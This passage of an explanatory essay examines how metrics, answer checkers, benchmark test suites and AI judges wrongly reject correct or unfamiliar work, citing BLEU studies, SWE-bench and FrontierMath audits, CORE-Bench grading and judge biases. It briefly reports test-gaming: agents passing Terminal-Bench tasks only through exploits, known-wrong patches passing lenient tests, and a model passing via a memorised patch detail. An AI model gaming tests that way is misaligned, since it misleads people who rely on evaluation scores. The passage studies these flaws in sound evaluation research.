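| System | Human rating (0 to 100) | BLEU with standard references | BLEU with paraphrased references |
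|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the standard references, the system that people rated lowest had the highest BLEU score. BLEU ranked all three systems as people did when it used the paraphrased references, although by margins of only 0.2 points. Paraphrasing also improved agreement for larger groups of systems, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The tau between BLEU and the human ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.79 for all 22 systems in the 2019 competition, and from 0.75 to 0.91 for the 2018 competition.

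Collecting more references helped less than one might expect. When Freitag and colleagues used two standard and two paraphrased references together, tau was 0.75, lower than with a single paraphrased one. Most of the matches still came from the standard references. For Facebook's system, the four-item sequence that most often matched the standard references was the German for ", he said." with its punctuation, and matching that is weak evidence of a good translation. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and a phrase about a 7.5 magnitude earthquake. Few phrases stay the same through both a translation and a thorough rewrite unless they carry some of the meaning, so the paraphrases changed which features raised a BLEU score.

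The choice of references also affects which systems people build. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compares two versions of one system, the first tuned for a high BLEU score against standard references and the second against paraphrased ones. On the standard test, the second version scored 39.8, 5.2 points lower than the first. Yet people gave it a higher average quality rating, 4.72 against 4.27, and preferred it for fluency 63.8% of the time, against 27.2% for the first. A developer who relied on the standard test would have rejected the better version. Freitag and colleagues suspect that researchers had already discarded some good techniques for this reason.

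### Evidence from 2026

Newer metrics can fail in the same way as those in the older translation studies. Grammar correction is a good test because a sentence with a mistake usually has several good repairs, from changing a word or two to rewriting the sentence so that it reads more naturally. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, compared many metrics with human judgements of corrections by twelve systems. They then added two sets of fluent corrections written by people. The table shows each metric's correlation with the human judgements of whole sentences.

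| Metric | Needs a reference? | Twelve systems | With the fluent human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | Yes | 0.24 | −0.66 |
| BERTScore | Yes | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| GLEU | Yes | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| JELV 2.0 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| SURE | No | 0.93 | 0.97 |

ERRANT compares the edits in a correction with those in the reference. A fluent rewrite contains many edits that the reference lacks, so ERRANT gave low scores to corrections that people thought were excellent. Two extreme points among fourteen can easily reverse a correlation, so the drop looks more dramatic than it is. Rank correlations also became negative but fell less, to −0.31 for ERRANT and −0.17 for BERTScore.

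GLEU and JELV 2.0 also use references, and both did better once the human corrections were included. A lot therefore depends on what the metric compares, not just on whether it uses a reference. SURE, which uses no reference, scored high, but it is Ryu and colleagues' own metric, so other researchers should check its scores.

A request for a chart can also have many good answers. Someone who asks a data assistant for sales by region might be equally happy with a bar chart or a map. *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) tested metrics on 120 responses from such assistants, each with a chart and a written explanation. The correlation with two experts' ratings was 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore. The paper's own metrics, which check a response against the question and the data without a reference answer, had a median correlation of 0.60.

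However, an earlier set of metrics by the same researchers did about as well, and those metrics do use references. They compare features that matter for the task, such as which data fields a chart uses and how it filters them, so this result agrees with the one for JELV 2.0. With only 120 responses, the study could have missed small differences between the two sets of metrics.

Palani and Setlur also examined 36 responses on which the two sets of metrics disagreed most. Annotators classed 44% of these as valid alternatives, 32% as harmless differences in phrasing and 24% as real errors. This confirms that valid alternatives cause many of the disagreements, but the percentages are not false rejection rates, because the responses were chosen for disagreement.

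Even small changes in wording can make a correct answer fail. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) changed only the spelling, date format or time format of correct answers. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the original answers all passed the exact-match test, but only 33.3% of the altered ones did. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is wide, at 36 to 92 percentage points. The score on DROP's other metric, which gives partial credit for matching words, fell from 100% to 77.2%.

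The same kind of change did less harm on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. An answer passes if it is more similar to a correct reference than to an incorrect one. The altered answers shared fewer words with the correct references but were still closer to them than to the incorrect ones, so the pass rate under BLEU was 97% both before and after the change. Comparing an answer with both correct and incorrect references protects it against small changes in wording, but would offer much less protection to an answer that resembles neither.

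Nayeem and Rafiei tested equivalent forms of the same answer, while the experiments with rewritten sentences and unexpected charts mostly tested alternative solutions. None of these experiments measured how metrics score strictly new answers, which researchers cannot collect in advance. Metrics that reject familiar paraphrases seem unlikely to do better with ideas that nobody had foreseen.

### Likelihood and AlphaGo's move 37

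A metric can also compare an output with past work as a whole. A language model trained on a large body of text assigns a probability to any new text, and a grader could use that probability as a score. This is more flexible than matching words, because a model can give a high probability to a sentence that wasn't in its training data. But the score still measures how typical the output is of past work, so bad work can score well if it is typical, and a new idea can score as low as a blunder. AI judges may favour familiar work for a related reason.

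A famous example comes from the March 2016 match between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game, AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 and went on to win. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict the moves of human experts.

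If AlphaGo had chosen the most humanlike move, it would not have played move 37. A threshold on the policy network's probabilities could not have identified the move either. More than 300 moves were legal at that point, and no expert would have considered most of them. A network that predicts experts well gives all of those moves tiny probabilities, as it did move 37.

AlphaGo found the move because it used the human probabilities only to guide its search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the version that beat the European champion in October 2015, and the version that played Lee Sedol worked in much the same way. They trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games, and it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They also trained a value network on games AlphaGo had played against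 itself, to estimate who would win from a given position.

During a game, AlphaGo explores possible continuations thousands of times. At each step it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is proportional to *P*(*a*) / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q*(*a*) is the average result of those tries. AlphaGo calculates each result by combining the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick simulated game played to the end. A move with a high probability of being played by a human starts with a large bonus *u*, so the search tries it early. The bonus shrinks with each try, and the results count for more.

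Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1, and the search has tried a popular move with *P* = 0.4 99 times, with an average result *Q* of 0.50. Its total is 0.50 + 0.4/100 = 0.504. An unpopular move with *P* = 0.0001 has an average result of 0.55 after 9 tries. Its total is 0.55 + 0.0001/10 = 0.55001, so the search follows it next. If the good results continue, the move will collect more visits, and AlphaGo finally plays the move with the most visits. An unlikely move therefore depends on its *Q*. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, explains that move 37 needed a very high *Q* to make up for its low probability.

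The human games were still useful for guiding the search. A Go position has too many continuations for a program to examine them all, so AlphaGo used the policy network to choose which moves to examine first. Silver and colleagues had also trained a stronger policy network through self-play, but AlphaGo played better when it searched with the one trained on human games. They suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves. Similarity to past work can therefore help a program find good candidates, even where it is a poor measure of their quality.

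Go also has rules that determine who has won, an advantage most open-ended tasks lack. AlphaGo could learn to estimate winning chances from millions of finished games without anyone having to define a good move. A research group training a value network for scientific ideas has no such supply of clear results. Even in Go, winning one game shows only that move 37 was good enough to win with, not that it was the best move available.

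### When similarity does work

The argument against similarity does not apply to every task or metric. A threshold *t* on similarity to the closest reference separates valid from invalid outputs perfectly if every valid output has a similarity of at least *t* to some reference and no invalid output does. A short list of ways to write one half would nearly meet this condition for the coin question in the first section. New valid answers fail the condition because they are too unlike every reference, and invalid near copies such as "the medicine raises blood pressure in adults" fail it because they are too similar to one.

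Builders can cover more correct answers by writing more references. If they add "this drug reduces hypertension in grown patients" to the medical example, the correct paraphrase scores 1 and the version with "worsens" scores 0.49, so a threshold can now separate them. Builders can also combine options instead of writing out every sentence. With three choices at each of five points in a sentence, fifteen options cover 243 translations. This works well for translation, where skilled people can foresee most of the options. But all 243 translations combine options that somebody thought of, so this method helps with alternative solutions but does little for new answers.

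A better approach is to compare the features that make an answer correct. For example, τ²-bench checks the final state of the airline's database, so any series of steps that produces the expected state can pass, even one that nobody foresaw. Programs that check whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent use the same idea. τ²-bench's check may still reject a valid answer that leads to a different acceptable result, as it arguably did with the ticket upgrade.

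For many tasks nobody knows how to write down the right features, but a program may be able to learn them from examples. A learned metric does not have to measure distance from its examples, just as someone who has studied many proofs can follow a proof by an unfamiliar method. SURE offers some evidence of this. Ryu and colleagues trained this metric on 2,400 pairs of corrections for which three AI judges agreed on the better one. In a separate experiment, they trained a version without the rewritten corrections they had generated for training. When the test included fluent rewrites, this version's correlation with human judgements of whole sentences was still 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a version trained on the generated rewrites.

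So a metric is unable to identify valid new answers only if its features leave out what makes an answer correct. It is harder to tell whether a learned metric has picked up the right features. Fluent rewriting is a familiar skill, and the language model underlying SURE had seen a great deal of fluent English before Ryu and colleagues trained it to judge corrections. A metric may rely on a feature that tracked correctness in all its examples but doesn't for a new kind of answer, and its developers may not find out until someone checks such an answer by other means.

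## How often do answer keys and test suites reject correct solutions?

In one study, rule-based checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of correct mathematics answers and between 42% and 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Audits of test suites rarely give a comparable rate because nobody has a full collection of correct programs to run through the tests. Auditors count faulty tasks instead, and they found serious faults in 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in about 30% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as its replacement. Most of the rejected work in these studies was either the expected answer in an equivalent form or a program that lacked some detail the task never mentioned, and very little of it was a new answer.

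### Answer checkers in mathematics and science

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers that developers use in training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected answers from several language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. The table gives each checker's recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) on one strong model's answers.

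| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. A rejection was much weaker evidence that an answer was wrong. The VERL checker accepted the smallest share of correct answers (the lowest recall) because it mostly compares characters and does not work out whether two formulas are equal.

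The false rejections that Huang and colleagues give as examples are correct answers written in a different form from the reference. In one, a model answered 45° and the reference was π/4, the same angle in radians. They could hardly have found any other kind of false rejection, since GPT-4o judged every answer by comparing it with the reference. The checkers' recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only those models can solve, whose answers the checkers then misjudge.

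The four checkers in Xin's audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten reference answers. Many failures have trivial causes. For the default configuration of one popular library, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and even a full stop after a formula could cause one. Two configurations of that library produced different results on 49.9% of the answers, so two laboratories could report quite different scores for identical outputs. These percentages do not predict how often a checker fails in practice, because models don't produce every rewriting equally often.

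The first section mentioned a dataset in which 38.5% of rejected responses were correct, a figure from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and kept the 226,000 answers that followed the required format but that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two other language models regraded these and agreed that about 87,000 were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those themselves and found only one that was wrong. The checker most often rejected correct answers because they were written in an equivalent form, with words mixed in with the mathematics, different formatting, or different notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

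Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives, but this figure covers only the rejected responses. Their other numbers suggest a false rejection rate of about 10%, the same as in the first section's illustration and close to the rates Huang and colleagues measured in mathematics. This estimate assumes that nearly all of the million answers followed the required format and that nearly all of the accepted ones were correct. The true rate would be higher if many answers didn't follow the format, or if the two models missed some correct ones.

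### Errors in the answer key

Even a correct answer in standard notation will fail if the reference answer is wrong. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that on 12 June Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so errors affected 42% of the benchmark.

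The changelog doesn't classify the errors, so the 42% can't be read as the share of problems on which correct answers had been marked wrong. A wrong reference answer causes every correct answer to be marked wrong and gives credit to anyone who makes the same mistake. But a badly worded problem may have no correct answer, in which case no correct answer was rejected.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three earlier corrections that show how much the type of error matters. In January 2026 the organisation found a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems. Five model configurations, four of them versions of GPT-5.2, had solved it and now received credit. The private part of the tier had only 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a second problem and retried it on every model that had scored over 10% on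 the tier. Only two solved it.

The third was a public sample problem that also had an error in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one. As with the airline ticket, whether those answers were correct depends on which of the two questions defines success.

### Tests that demand more than the task states

Tests often depend on details that only the original programmer's solution has, so they can wrongly reject another program that does the same thing.

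SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature. The project's programmers later resolved the issue with a pull request, a bundle of changes to the code and its tests. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

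OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on these tasks had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

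The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The numbers of tasks in the table follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require implementation details that the task does not state | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for functions that the task does not mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
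| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

One of the narrow tests concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The original patch happened to include a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although that name doesn't appear in the issue. It is easy to foresee a correct patch that uses a different name, but the test file would crash on it before checking any diagrams.

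The example of a wide test comes from the algebra library SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and a given number *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. For instance, it missed 0 as a fifth root of 289 (17 × 17) modulo 17. The task describes only this bug, but the tests also cover two other problems that the original pull request fixed. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two. Those patches did everything the models had been asked to do, although SymPy's maintainers would have wanted more.

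In its summary, OpenAI says all 82 tasks have tests that reject functionally correct work. In its detailed account, however, it says the faults are in the tests, the problem description or both, and it says little about the seven tasks that fit neither main category. The evidence for false rejection is clearest for the 49 tasks with narrow tests.

The 59.4% also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. Some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't choose may also have narrow tests, since we know only that those tests accept the patches o3 usually writes.

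The 16.4% figure is also not a false rejection rate, because some correct patches pass narrow tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. A narrow test can therefore favour a model that has memorised the original patch over one that solves the problem independently.

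### SWE-Bench Pro and lenient tests

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, supervised by a researcher who made the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and OpenAI counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

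Not every broken task causes correct work to fail. OpenAI's categories include overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, but also tests that check too little and accept incomplete patches. In the agents' review, 4.1% of the benchmark fell into this last category, compared with 9.4% in the engineers' review. If each task counts once, under its main fault, that leaves 23.3% and 24.7% of the benchmark, respectively, with a fault that could make correct work fail. The two reviews therefore differ less on these faults than on the total share of broken tasks.

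An independent reviewer used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that lenient tests were among the most common faults. OpenAI may have found fewer of them because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures.

The same reviewer found a test that requires wrong behaviour. A program called flipt had an operator named "is not one of", which by mistake did the same as "is one of". Its programmers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test requires "false" and so rejects any correct solution.

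SWE-bench Verified also has lenient tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. They conclude that test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs, whereas answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. OpenAI's audits do not contradict this, because both began with tasks that looked suspicious or that a model had failed. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Such tests can require a specific function name and still miss a serious bug.

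### Tasks that no agent passes

If every system fails a task, the task may be very hard, or its tests may be faulty. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations for the third version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work. Of its 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass, meaning that no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt. They put these tasks through a series of checks, in the order of the table, and classified each by the first description that fitted.

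| What the records showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The task author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| An agent could pass, but only with an exploit | 4 |
| The author's solution passed every time anyone ran it | 78 |
| Not enough evidence to decide | 21 |

So at least 26 of the 125 zero scores don't measure how hard the task is. For one task, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent had done any substantial work. The 14 tasks in the first row are not necessarily all false rejections, because the author's solution may have been wrong rather than the tests.

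These checks cannot detect a narrow test, so they do not prove that the 78 tasks in the fourth row are really difficult. The original pyreverse patch passes its own tests because it contains `get_annotation`, and the task would be in the fourth row if every agent had chosen a different name. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge that a passing reference solution does not show that other valid solutions would pass. For 53 of the 78 tasks, the records contain only a single run of the author's solution.

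They also looked at 555 proposed tasks that never entered the benchmark. Reviewers rejected some because the tests were fitted too closely to one solution, and others because the tasks were too hard. Agents passed only about 10% of the time on tasks rejected for either reason. A narrow test can thus produce the same low pass rate as a difficult problem, so benchmark builders who look for tasks with low pass rates risk including tasks with narrow tests along with the hard ones.

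### Correct methods that the builders did not expect

The closest thing to a new answer in any of these audits comes from CORE-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to run the code and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's developers, explains how Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

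| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, original grading | 42% |
| Claude Code as the scaffold, original grading | 78% |
| Claude Code as the scaffold, corrected grading | 95% |

Most of the increase, 36 of the 53 percentage points, came from a change of scaffold rather than from grading. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run commands and use tools. The researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the benchmark's standard scaffold with one based on Anthropic's Claude Code. The developers are not sure why this helped so much, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard scaffold.

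The remaining 17 points came from grading errors. After reading the agent's work, the developers marked its answers to eight tasks as correct. They also removed one task that had become impossible because the data it needed was no longer online. The original benchmark had 45 tasks, according to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a later paper on its correction, so a score of 78% is 35 passes. In the final score, the agent passed 42 of 44 tasks. That is only seven more passes, so one of the eight answers may already have counted as correct.

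On these figures, the agent had ten failures under the original grading. Seven of those answers were correct, one task was impossible, and only two were real failures. The false rejection rate was 7 out of 42, or about 17%, but 70% of the rejected answers were correct. The strong system in the first section had a similar gap.

Some of the correct answers failed because of a rule for numerical results. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain 95% of further results. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula for this range is

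*m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3).

If the code returns exactly the same number each time, *s* is zero and the range shrinks to that number. A practically equivalent answer then fails if it differs in a distant decimal place because computers handle decimals slightly differently. Other answers failed because the task was ambiguous and the grader accepted only one reading of it.

In other cases, Claude Opus 4.5 used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the developers had in mind. They write that they had not anticipated this, so these answers count as new, but only modestly. They do not report how many of the eight were like this.

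The developers of CORE-Bench discovered the errors only once an agent was good enough to run into them. When they built the benchmark, the best agent scored about 20%, and few attempts got far enough for an unusual but correct method to matter. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* gives the same explanation for why faults in the tasks had stayed hidden. Automatic grading had worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, but the developers had to read the agent's answers to find out whether the remaining failures were real.

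## Do human and AI judges recognise correct work that is unfamiliar?

AI judges often reject correct answers to problems that are hard for them, but there is much weaker evidence that they reject work merely because it is unfamiliar. Human reviewers in one grant competition gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, though some journals accept novel papers more often than conventional ones. This matters because the usual remedy for a faulty answer key or test suite is to have a person or a language model read the work. That reader can follow an unexpected method, as CORE-Bench's developers did, but may also mistake an unfamiliar method for a wrong one.

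### Measuring a preference for predictable text

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The lower the probability of the token that actually comes next, the more the text surprises the model. For a text *y* of *n* tokens, written in answer to a prompt *x*, the average surprise is

*S*(*y*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

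With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e^*S*, where *S* is the average surprise. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one eighth, the average surprise is about 2.08 nats and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri used perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a model to predict, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) to explain why AI judges favour their own writing. They found that judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whoever had written it. A model can easily predict its own writing, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. It would also put new answers at a disadvantage, since they tend to be hard to predict.

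*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) later found a weaker link when judges chose between two answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English, so perplexity could not explain this bias.

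In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked whether training gives a model this taste. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, through later training on example answers and ranked pairs of answers. At each stage the model wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They then fitted the equation

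*p* = *a* + *b* × (difference in surprise) + *c* × (difference in log length),

where *p* is the judge's probability of choosing the first story as the better one. A negative *b* means that the judge leans towards the more predictable story.

Training made the models' own writing much more predictable. The average surprise of Zephyr's stories, measured by the other family's base model, fell from 2.105 to 1.581 nats after the first stage (perplexity fell from 8.2 to 4.9). But the models' judgements hardly changed. OLMo-2's *b* went from −0.057 to −0.069, and Zephyr's from +0.024 to +0.076, away from predictable stories. The average pair that OLMo-2 judged differed by 0.40 nats, so even its final *b* would shift its choice by less than 3 percentage points.

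The study used only ten story prompts, and its data cannot rule out that training added a shift of about 5 points for pairs with very large differences in surprise. It also tested small models on fiction, which has no correct answers, so a large model judging an unusual proof could behave differently.

A judge may also be right to prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed in predictability, but could not. They made some stories less predictable by increasing the randomness with which the model chose words. In one of these, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read eight pairs of both kinds without knowing which story was more predictable, and thought the more predictable one was better in six. Eight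 pairs prove little, but they show why researchers have to hold quality fixed before they can call such a preference a bias.

### Preferring one's own answers

Self-preference raises the same difficulty, because a judge's own answer may be better. If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and its rival answers 50%, a judge based on the stronger model will often prefer that model's answers even if it has no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews several studies that try to separate bias from a correct preference for better answers. One found that on tasks with checkable answers, most of the self-preference of strong judges was warranted because their answers were right. Another reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style.

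Żatuchin also re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The same five models wrote the model descriptions, so the data can separate a general preference for model-written text from a preference for a model's own text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how often each model chose model-written text, the models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The design would have detected a 5-point preference for their own text 97% of the time.

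If models share a preference, adding a second AI judge from another company will not correct it. Żatuchin runs a business that measures how AI systems describe brands, and warns readers that the question bears on it. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier, and preferring one product description to another is not the same as judging which is correct.

Some biases remain after researchers control for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant on three of four scoring dimensions once the analysis controlled for the work's quality and each judge's severity. But telling a judge that work was its own, or another model's, changed the score even when the work was identical. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), in which no judge scored its own output, reports that judges favoured other models from their own family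 by 3.4 to 8.4 points. These effects are large enough to change a close ranking, but none of the studies shows that a judge fails correct work because its method is new.

### Common words in reward models

Developers use reward models to score responses when training another model. Most reward models start from a model trained to predict text, so they could carry over a preference for whatever is common. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this with one-word answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also asked about the best thing and the worst thing.

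Most of the models gave higher scores to more frequent words. However, positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and "love" deserves a higher score than "massacres" as the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment (how positive or negative each word is). The table shows how many of the ten models still gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

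| Question | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment probably explains much of the effect on the question about the best thing, and less of it on the question about the greatest thing. It does not explain the effect on the question about the worst thing, where common words are if anything too positive to be good answers. Christian and colleagues suspect that the scores reflect word frequencies from the underlying language model. Their counts show how many models had a significant effect but not its size, and the questions have no correct answers. A reward model could undervalue rare words in one-word answers and still judge a long argument on its merits.

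### False rejections on hard problems

In the clearest evidence of false rejection, a judge's ability matters more than its taste. Gupta and Joshi report that AI judges in one study rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had fifteen language models try each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning 64 times. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the models, and divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The same models then acted as judges. For each problem, a judge saw eight responses from each model, four correct and four incorrect where possible. It had no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

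In all three subjects, judges accepted correct responses more often when the problems were easier. Zhou and colleagues read examples of the judges' reasoning and found that judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the response with their own answer, which was more often wrong on harder problems. The researchers then used another model to search for such mistakes on a large scale and found them in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. An AI judge with no answer key may therefore reject correct work because its own answer is wrong.

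Some of these rejections may have been more reasonable than they look. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer was right, and about half of the problems were multiple-choice. A weak model can guess the right option after a nonsensical argument, and such guesses make up a larger share of the correct responses on hard problems. A judge that rejects one of them is wrong about the answer but may be right about the reasoning. A problem can also be hard without being new, since a difficult calculation can follow a standard method. Still, a judge that relies on its own solution has little basis for judging responses to a problem it cannot solve.

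Even with stronger judges, accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65%, averaged over correct and incorrect responses, where guessing would give 50%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can solve many of the same problems. But the newer models will presumably make the same kind of mistake on problems at the edge of their own ability, where new answers would be most useful.

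The judges also had more trouble spotting wrong answers from strong models. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger judges, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. So fluent, orderly reasoning is poor evidence that an unfamiliar solution is right.

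### Judging whether an idea is new

Whether something is new and whether it is right are separate questions. A judge has to check a proof's steps to decide if it is right, and has to know what other people have already proved to decide if it is new.

AI judges can mistake nonsense for creative work. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked one of their trained Zephyr judges which was more creative, a story or the same words in random order, it chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When they asked which was better, it chose the story 88% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the judge treated unusual text as creative, whether or not it made sense.

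*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compared AI judgements of novelty with those of peer reviewers. Schopf and Färber took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored novelty separately. They kept only papers on which the reviewers' scores differed by at most one point, and used a language model to write a short description of each paper's idea. This left 1,381 ideas, each scored from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). They tested seven models on 277 of these ideas, giving the models the titles and abstracts of related work alongside each idea.

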